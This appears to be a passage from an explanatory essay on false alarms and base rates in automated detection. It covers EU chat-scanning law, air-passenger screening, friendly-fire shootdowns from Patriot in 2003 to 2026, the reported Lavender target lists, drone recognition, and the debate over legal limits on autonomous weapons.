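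Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of scanning, argues that the Commission has failed to show that scanning works. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he points out that the data don't link scanning to convictions and that the Commission admits they are "insufficient" to settle whether scanning is proportionate. His criticism of the EU-wide figures is fair, and the Commission's reply that nothing indicates scanning is disproportionate is weak when the data are so poor. But the Swedish convictions are evidence that some reports lead to offenders. Breyer's complaint about significant error rates applies much more to classifiers than to fingerprint matching.

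Police forces fear losing these reports. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* shows that the director of Europol, the EU's police agency, was concerned when the legal basis for scanning was about to expire. The effects of encryption indicate what might happen when scanning stops. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, which NCMEC attributes partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption and ceasing to scan. Nobody knows how many victims went unfound as a result, because what the scans would have shown can't be counted.

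### The law on scanning private messages

EU privacy law generally forbids companies from scanning private messages. A temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child abuse, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026. Negotiations to extend it had failed in March because the European Parliament wanted to change its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat announced they would keep scanning anyway, as The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reports.

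In July 2026 the EU adopted a new exception that lasts until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Companies that use it should limit false positives "to the maximum extent possible", offer a way to complain and publish their error figures. The wording does not specify an acceptable false-positive rate, and companies' figures under the earlier law had little in common.

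Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions in late November, based largely on a leaked German diplomatic cable. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

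The dispute over known and new images also involves look-alikes. A law limited to known images would have spared the two fathers, whose photographs were in no database. But it would also miss a child whose abuser has just begun to share pictures, the child police most urgently need to find.

Aiming searches at specific users would raise the base rate. If a judge allowed scanning only of accounts in which, on average, one item in 100 was illegal, the classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity would have a precision of about 90%, instead of 0.24%. This assumes that suspects' accounts contain no more look-alikes than other people's, which might not hold if many suspects were parents. Such searches would also miss every offender whom nobody yet suspected.

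### Screening air passengers

EU countries also scan air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. As with images, they use two techniques. One compares passengers with police databases, and its look-alikes include people who share a name with a suspect. The other searches for suspicious patterns, such as a last-minute booking, payment in cash or a long trip without luggage. Someone rushing to a family funeral might fit several of these.

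Staff must check each automatic match before passing it on, and they reject most of them. In Germany, the system processed about 153 million passengers in 2024. Comparing their data with databases produced 207,409 matches, of which staff passed on about 90,000, or 43%, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. Across the EU in 2019, software flagged 0.59% of passengers and staff passed on 0.11%, or fewer than one in five of those flagged.

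A person whose match passes this check is not necessarily a criminal. heise online's *BKA* reports 1,525 arrests in Germany in 2024, about 1.7% of the number of matches passed on. However, many police alerts have purposes other than arrest, such as recording a suspect's movements or finding a missing person, so the other 98% were not all false alarms.

In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland to estimate how many false alarms people would accept in passenger screening. Each person read about a group of 200 passengers, of whom a computer had wrongly flagged between one and 30 and correctly flagged between none and four. They then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent people's privacy.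 From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 sea passengers.

For air travel, the respondents would have tolerated false matches equal to 13% of passengers. That is roughly 170 times as many as German staff rejected, which was about 0.08% of passengers. Wernick and colleagues calculate that a 13% rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

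The estimate probably overstates what people would accept in practice. It is close to 30, the largest number shown to respondents, and the scenario assumed that officers always cleared innocent passengers. Finns also have unusually high trust in their police, and respondents may have imagined the false alarms happening to other people.

The number of criminals caught made no detectable difference to how tolerant people were, although it affects precision. In a scenario with 26 false alarms, precision would be 13% if the system also caught four criminals and zero if it caught none. People do not seem to have taken precision into account, so their tolerance is poor evidence that they would accept a system with low precision.

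## Investigations of mistaken targets

Germany discloses how many of the passenger matches made by its software are rejected by staff, but armed forces rarely publish error rates for the systems that help them choose targets. Most of the public evidence comes from investigations of single mistakes, which explain how an error happened but usually can't show how often such errors occur. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a partial exception, because the investigators also published the number of friendly flights.

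### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, the US and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas the units were defending. The units fired at all nine, and none of the missiles did damage. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the units let at least six more missiles pass because of where they were going to land.

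The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March they hit a British Tornado after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 after reporting a ballistic missile. Three crew members died in the two incidents.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for each missile the Patriots engaged. If all 60 units had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and two errors would be a rate of one in 1.2 million. This is only a rough guide, because no single radar covered all of Iraq. The board says the possible observations numbered in the millions but gives no error rate.

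Patriot units wrongly fired on two of 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Yet Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts two mistakes among 11 engagements, or 18%. Since the units engaged every missile that threatened a defended area, their likelihood ratio was about 20,500, compared with 55 for AI-supported mammography, but their precision was only 82% (nine of 11). If Iraq had fired 100 missiles at defended areas and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two errors would have left precision at 98%. With only nine missiles, reaching 99% would have required wrongly firing on no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

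Two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows that the Tornado was a look-alike for an anti-radiation missile. Its flight path met the software's criteria for one as it began descending towards its base in Kuwait. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

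The Patriot crew also checked the aircraft with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, while silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Suppose the equipment failed on one sortie in 100. Then 410 friendly sorties and nine missiles would have been silent, so only about 2% of silent objects would have been missiles. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, but the broad criteria made that evidence weak too.

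The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A US investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

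### How a second look failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, Hawley writes, the officer directing the batteries saw a reported missile and ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The confirmation step failed because the same order both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire.

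Two batteries had reported the missile. According to a US military summary in the AI Incident Database, the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. If the same interference affected both batteries, their errors were not independent and the second report added little evidence that the missile was real.

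The two accounts differ on what the radars detected. According to the military summary, the batteries mistook the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, the track matched no real object, and the interceptor flew towards it, searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the ground radar did not mistake the jet for a missile, and the amount of friendly traffic did not affect how often false tracks appeared, though it would still have affected the chance that an interceptor chasing one would find an aircraft.

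### The board's three causes and its remedy

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. First, IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems did not share what they detected, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were largely automatic, to suit heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

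This mismatch had a long history. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a miss would have been far worse than a false alarm. Patriot works lower down, where there is more clutter and a mistake can kill friendly pilots. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. In effect, the Army had moved the software outside its operational design domain.

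There had been warnings as early as the 1991 war, for which the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 20 false detections and 22 to 24 Patriot missiles fired at targets that did not exist. It found no such firings after 23 January, presumably because engineers had removed at least some sources of error by changing the equipment and software. But Boese reports that Patriots also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002.

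To address the mismatch, the board mainly recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended a working IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would have given the officer in the F/A-18 case a clear choice whether to fire. It is less clear that more control would have saved the Tornado, because that crew did decide to fire, based on the evidence the software gave them.

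Hawley doubts that a person at the controls is enough of a safeguard. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and people are bad at staying alert for hours while watching for a rare event. He still favours a high level of automation against attacks by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm human operators.

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force went further and forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also faced no more missiles, so nobody learned whether permission would have come in time. Failing to intercept a real missile can also be deadly. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, discusses a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile in a 1991 attack that killed 28 US soldiers.

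### Cases in which people decided

If operator control were enough to prevent mistakes like these, they should be rare when people choose each target. The table lists cases in which, as far as is known, a person decided to fire.

| Aircraft lost | Taken for | Real threats nearby | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Fighter jet | Armed boats | 290 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Cruise missile | None, but Iran expected a US attack | 176 |
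| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Cruise missile | Missiles and drones | 0 |
| Three US F-15Es, March 2026 | Not established | Aircraft, missiles and drones | 0 |
| US F-16, December 2026 | Not established | Missiles and drones | 0 |

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian military jets. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code. The military code probably came from a military aircraft at the airport, so sharing the airport both made the airliner easy to mistake for a military jet and led to false evidence that it was one. The captain had less than four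 minutes to decide, and more trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner here.

Crowded airspace explains less of the mistake in the Ukrainian case, because several other airliners had left the same airport safely that morning. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but kept Tehran's airport open. According to Iran's investigation, a missile crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing along a normal civil route therefore seemed to be coming from somewhere else, and the crew lost the best evidence that it was harmless. They could not reach their superiors and fired without permission. Canadian government investigators later called Iran's account incomplete, though they found no evidence that the attack was premeditated.

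### The jets returning to the Truman

The USS Gettysburg case is much closer to the Tornado case. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

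The jets were flying towards the ships during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Was Downed By Friendly Fire As Jets Were About To Land* reports that the carrier's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones in the preceding hours. Returning jets and incoming missiles both approach a carrier group, so the cruiser's crew needed other evidence to tell them apart.

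Most of that evidence was missing. The data link that ships and jets use to share their positions had failed for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on watch did not know the ship's IFF was faulty, and that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Navy later found the same kind of IFF fault on other warships.

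The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they used the wrong base rate. If no friendly jets are in the air, almost any unknown object flying towards the ship is hostile, even if it moves like a jet.

The Navy's investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the mistake to a lack of joint training and to a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning the crew did not do enough to correct their captain. The cruiser, the Gettysburg, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

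### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived.

The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes reports from unnamed officials that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at the F-15Es soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Video fits this version, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. If the reports are right, the pilot could have looked at the jets before firing but still misidentified them. Western procedures normally require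 a visual check when IFF doesn't identify an aircraft. The drones may have made the pilot expect hostile aircraft, but this is a guess until investigators explain the decision.

The Defense Daily opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that the allies' air defences worked in parallel, with each country seeing only its own picture of the sky. This closely resembles the second shortfall the Defense Science Board named two decades earlier.

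An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after another US aircraft mistakenly targeted the jet, according to a preliminary finding that Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The incident followed several drone and missile threats against ships and US forces. In *Iran war*, Abraham counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire since the war began.

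### Does operator control help?

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes a more modest claim for human control. He argues that people make mistakes too, but if they must approve each shot, they have a chance to stop after the first error. An autonomous weapon could repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition.

The Gettysburg provides mixed evidence for this. Its crew fired at the second jet about a minute after firing at the first, and Air Force Times reports that a responsible officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though someone had radioed "Stop shooting at us." But the crew never fired at the third jet, whereas in Kuwait, if the reports are correct, the pilot fired at all three jets. A person can interrupt a series of errors only after learning of the first one, and the ship's faulty links delayed that.

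In most of these cases, the person who fired had false evidence or lacked the evidence needed to identify the aircraft. More control would not have supplied that evidence. A working IFF system or a shared radar picture would have helped both people and machines, so the board's first two causes seem at least as important as the third.

These cases can't show whether people or automatic systems make mistakes more often, because investigators study the disasters and nobody counts the uneventful decisions. Suppose two ships each shoot down one friendly jet. One ship had correctly left 1,000 friendly aircraft alone, and the other 100,000. The second crew's error rate is about a hundredth of the first's, but the two investigations could read almost identically.

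The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg's mistake, and more than 30 US warships took part in the Red Sea fighting over about two years. These figures give some idea of how many targets there were, but not of how many friendly aircraft the crews tracked and correctly spared. Even for Patriot, the sortie count doesn't show how often operators overruled a false track. Since ships like the Vincennes record their radar data, a navy could estimate such numbers by reviewing a random sample of recorded tracks, including those that nobody fired at.

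### Lists of people in Gaza

An army that picks targets from intelligence records has more time than an air-defence crew, but the people it considers have no transponder to identify them as harmless. In April 2024, the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that the list reached about 37,000 people, and that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct.

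If the 90% held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so the false positive rate would have been below 0.2%. That is lower than in any of the medical trials, but each false alarm could lead to an air strike. Two of the officers said that, early in the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

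The look-alikes in the article include militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's former phone. The officers said the number of names depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas member, and that a broader definition brought in more police and civil defence staff. The precision measured in the sample might therefore not have held after the definition changed.

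The officers described a weak confirmation step. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. This could catch a woman whom the program had listed by mistake, but any man who merely shared a militant's name would still be cleared for attack.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. Nobody outside the military has published the sample, so the 10% error rate is an allegation about an internal check. The figure might be roughly right, but outsiders can't tell how the military chose the names or what counted as correct.

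### Decoys in Ukraine

The reported look-alikes in Gaza were mostly people going about their lives, whereas both sides in Ukraine build look-alikes on purpose. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukrainian officials supplied that count and had a reason to advertise the decoys' success, but the decoys are cheap enough to be worth building even if the true number was lower.

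If a drone's camera can't distinguish a wooden launcher from a real one, each extra decoy lowers the share of flagged objects that are real launchers. The attacker can respond with a different sensor, such as one that detects engine heat, and the defender can then add a heater to the decoy.

Russia uses decoys against air defences. In November 2024, the Associated Press reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine. If the defenders could not tell decoys from armed drones, more than half of their shots would hit harmless drones. They might still be right to fire at everything, because one armed drone can destroy an apartment, but the decoys would make them run out of expensive interceptors sooner.

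Armies also disguise real targets. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A person would probably still recognise it. As with the face matchers that ignore moles, the image contains enough information to identify the target, but the classifier does not use it.

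### How well drones recognise targets

The best-known performance figures from Ukraine measure how well drones reach a target that a person has chosen, which is a simpler task than recognising targets. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In many of these systems, an operator picks the target and the software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link.

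Figures on recognition itself are older and less encouraging. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in a US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time. Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in images, was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program for spotting missiles that had seemed about 90% accurate. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on images from a different sensor at a steeper angle. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so current systems may do much better. But the drop in accuracy when conditions changed resembles what researchers found with medical images and harmful text.

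None of these figures includes a false positive rate, which is needed to judge where a drone could safely choose its own targets. Suppose a drone recognises 60% of tanks and mistakes 3% of tractors for tanks. Over an armoured column of 20 tanks with one tractor nearby, it would flag 12 tanks on average and almost never the tractor. But it would flag a tractor as often as a tank over farmland with 20 tractors and one tank. If an army reported only the 60%, readers could not tell that the drone was less suitable for use over the farmland.

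### A gun alarm and a face match

Civilian systems can also lead armed police to confront people by mistake. On 20 October 2025, software that searches school camera images for guns flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him.

The school system's confirmation step worked. Its security staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. But the principal had not seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert, the software's maker, said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to bring a possible threat to people for quick review. That fairly describes a system that refers cases, but only if nobody acts on an alert before the review is finished.

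Alarms from software that looks for guns on school cameras will mostly be false, even if the software is good, because guns are so rare in schools. Suppose the cameras in a district of 100 schools catch one real gun a year, and each school has one false alarm a month. Only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. If police responded to every alarm, far more students would be exposed to armed officers than to a gunman, but a single missed gun could lead to many deaths. A fast and reliable review of each alarm is therefore more valuable than a small gain in sensitivity.

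The police had more time in the case of Richard Dillon, whom they arrested in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away. The police relied mainly on a face search that had matched a picture of the suspect to Dillon's photo. They later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the department. CBS News describes his arrest as one of more than a dozen in recent years linked to face recognition, but as with the shootdowns, this count doesn't give an error rate.

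A face search picks out people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it finds is likely to be a look-alike. Showing that person's photo to a witness is then a poor check, because the same resemblance may fool the witness. Evidence of where the person was at the time of the crime does not depend on their face. Police could have used phone or payment records to test Dillon's alibi before arresting him.

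## Rules that confine autonomy to certain surroundings

A drone that hits mostly tanks when it attacks an armoured column could hit as many tractors as tanks over farmland. One answer is to restrict where people may activate such a weapon. Armed forces already mostly observe such limits, but states have argued for more than a decade about whether to make them binding. Makers of automated cars and medical software already work under comparable rules.

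### Where armed forces use autonomous weapons now

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and strikes targets on its own once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from December 2025, classes landmines, ships' anti-missile guns and some *loitering munitions*, which circle an area until they detect a target, as autonomous. It excludes drones that only steer themselves to a target an operator has chosen, and software that only suggests targets. The definition would therefore exclude a software-generated target list like the one reported in Gaza, even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each name.

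According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them and can stop an attack. Mines are the main exception, and they have killed and injured many civilians.

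These practices fit the base-rate arithmetic. Few harmless objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile does, and during an attack the base rate of real missiles is high. We can infer from these practices where armed forces have been willing to trust the weapons, but not how well the weapons perform there, because the ICRC gives no error rates. The ICRC thinks the limits are loosening as armies add AI to targeting, develop swarms and buy loitering munitions for attack.

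### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects the user cannot predict, which would probably include weapons that keep learning after activation. It would allow others within these limits:

- **Target type:** only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks.
- **Area and duration:** a restricted zone and a restricted time.
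- **Scale:** a maximum number of strikes.
- **Situation:** only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off or, where that is not feasible, a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

A gunner can check a particular truck before firing at it, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The commander therefore has to judge the legality of every possible strike in advance, anywhere the weapon operates and for as long as it is active. The ICRC argues that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

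Most of the limits correspond to a term in the formula for expected false alarms, which multiplies density, area, time and the error rate per object. Operating only in places without civilians lowers the density of look-alikes, and choosing a suitable target type lowers the error rate for each one. Limits on area and duration reduce those terms directly. A maximum number of strikes can stop a series of errors early, but it doesn't make any single strike more likely to be right.

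The proposed ban on targeting people is based on how quickly their legal status can change. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender is protected and one about to raise it to fire is not, but the two movements may look much the same to a sensor.

### Why tanks are safer targets than trucks

Under the laws of war, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is a target by nature, but a hotel that houses troops is a target because of its use, and only while the troops are there.

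The ICRC gives two reasons for restricting autonomous weapons to the first kind. One is that a warship's status rarely changes between the weapon's activation and its strike. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A classifier could recognise the bus perfectly and still cause an unlawful attack. If one bus in 20 carried troops at any given time, and all 20 looked the same from outside, at most 5% of the strikes on them would hit troops, however good the software was.

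The other reason to confine autonomous weapons to certain surroundings is that civilian objects resemble military targets more closely in some places than in others. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But if soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks, a weapon set to strike those trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

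The argument about changing status holds in any setting, but the argument about appearance depends on what else is nearby. A tank has few look-alikes in an empty desert and more on a building site. Some armoured ambulances, which the law protects, share a hull with troop carriers. Restricting the type of target also does little to protect friendly forces, since air-defence crews have repeatedly mistaken friendly jets for enemy jets and missiles, which are military by nature. Rules that limit the type of target therefore need to limit the situation as well.

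### The case for judging each use

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues against the ban on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch called for in 2012. The two lawyers, both then at the US Naval War College, accept that existing law would forbid some conceivable designs, but argue that the legality of others would depend on how they were used. They expect human control to become a military handicap, because enemies can jam the link to an operator and combat may become too fast for people to follow. They also warn that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

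They called a ban premature because no such weapons had "left the drawing board". That was true only under a definition that excluded supervised systems such as Patriot, which the ICRC's definition includes. The ICRC also does not propose a complete ban, so some of their objections do not apply to its proposal.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law regulates the use of weapons rather than the weapons themselves. Wood gives the example of an army using autonomous anti-tank weapons in an area where civilians are driving heavy construction vehicles. The weapons may strike some of these vehicles because they match the target profile. Wood argues that this could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's tanks is critical, no available weapon is more discriminating, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military gain. The commander has to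 weigh these factors, and the decision's legality depends on the information reasonably available at the time.

The ICRC reaches the opposite conclusion on almost the same facts. It considers activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Wood treats a foreseeable false alarm as a harm to weigh against the military gain, much like harm to civilians who happen to be near a proper target, while the ICRC takes it to mean that nobody can properly aim the weapon in that place. Lower error rates would make the problem rarer but would not settle which view is right.

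Error rates affect how well case-by-case judgment can work. A weapon might, for example, strike 80% of the tanks in its area and 30% of the construction vehicles.

| Vehicles in the area | Tanks struck | Construction vehicles struck | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tanks, 5 construction vehicles | 16 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 2 tanks, 5 construction vehicles | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52% |

Wood's approach could permit the first attack and forbid the second, while the ICRC's limits would forbid both. This flexibility is the best argument for judging each case individually, since following a fixed rule sometimes means giving up a large military gain to avoid a small risk.

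But the commander would need to know the 30% figure and roughly how many vehicles of each kind were there. Wood expects a reliable weapon's mistakes to be fairly predictable. That is plausible for look-alikes the maker has tested, but in laboratory tests of other classifiers, nobody could have predicted the error rates on unfamiliar look-alikes from earlier results. Under a fixed rule, the commander only has to find out whether civilian vehicles are present.

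The history of landmines gives some support to fixed rules. The ICRC recounts that states agreed in 1996 to require fencing, monitoring and other precautions around mines. A large majority soon decided that these precautions were not enough for mines triggered by people, and agreed in 1997 to ban those mines. However, a mine that reacts to a footstep cannot tell a soldier from a child, so the history of mines is an imperfect guide to weapons with better sensors.

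### Starting with easier surroundings

A US research organisation, CNA (2018), proposed a middle course that it called "crawl-walk-run". Armed forces would first use autonomous weapons under water and in air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. They would learn from the results and then assess whether the weapons suited harder settings. CNA acknowledged that air defence still carries a risk of friendly fire.

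Part of its case is that human judgment at the moment of firing is a weak safeguard. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Drones there caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras. CNA attributes this to problems such as a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. Casualties fell after commanders began making some decisions earlier. For example, they had intelligence staff record normal civilian activity before an operation, so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat.

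Gradual expansion is sensible, but success in an easy setting is little evidence that a weapon will succeed in the next one. A weapon that has never encountered a civilian vehicle could not have mistaken one for a tank, just as the detector of price jumps could not raise a false alarm on a calendar where every date was real. Before anyone armed the weapon in a new setting, it would need to be tested against the look-alikes found there.

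CNA also recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons strike the wrong target. It argues that if the autonomous ones erred less often, the laws of war might require their use as a precaution. The comparison would have to be between weapons used in the same surroundings, or autonomous weapons would look safer only because armies had kept them out of cities.

### Where the law on weapons stands

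The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not confine them to particular surroundings. The January 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Autonomous weapons generally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects from this approval, so weapons for some of the more familiar settings get a lighter review.

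Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its terms because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means as the military adds AI to its arsenal. The wording determines which weapons go through the senior review.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Earlier drafts would have restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft dropped that restriction, and the ICRC asked states to put it back. The draft still required users to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026),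 the expert group adopted a heavily weakened report in September.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold, the text at about 2 a.m. on the last night proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 the proposal was only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

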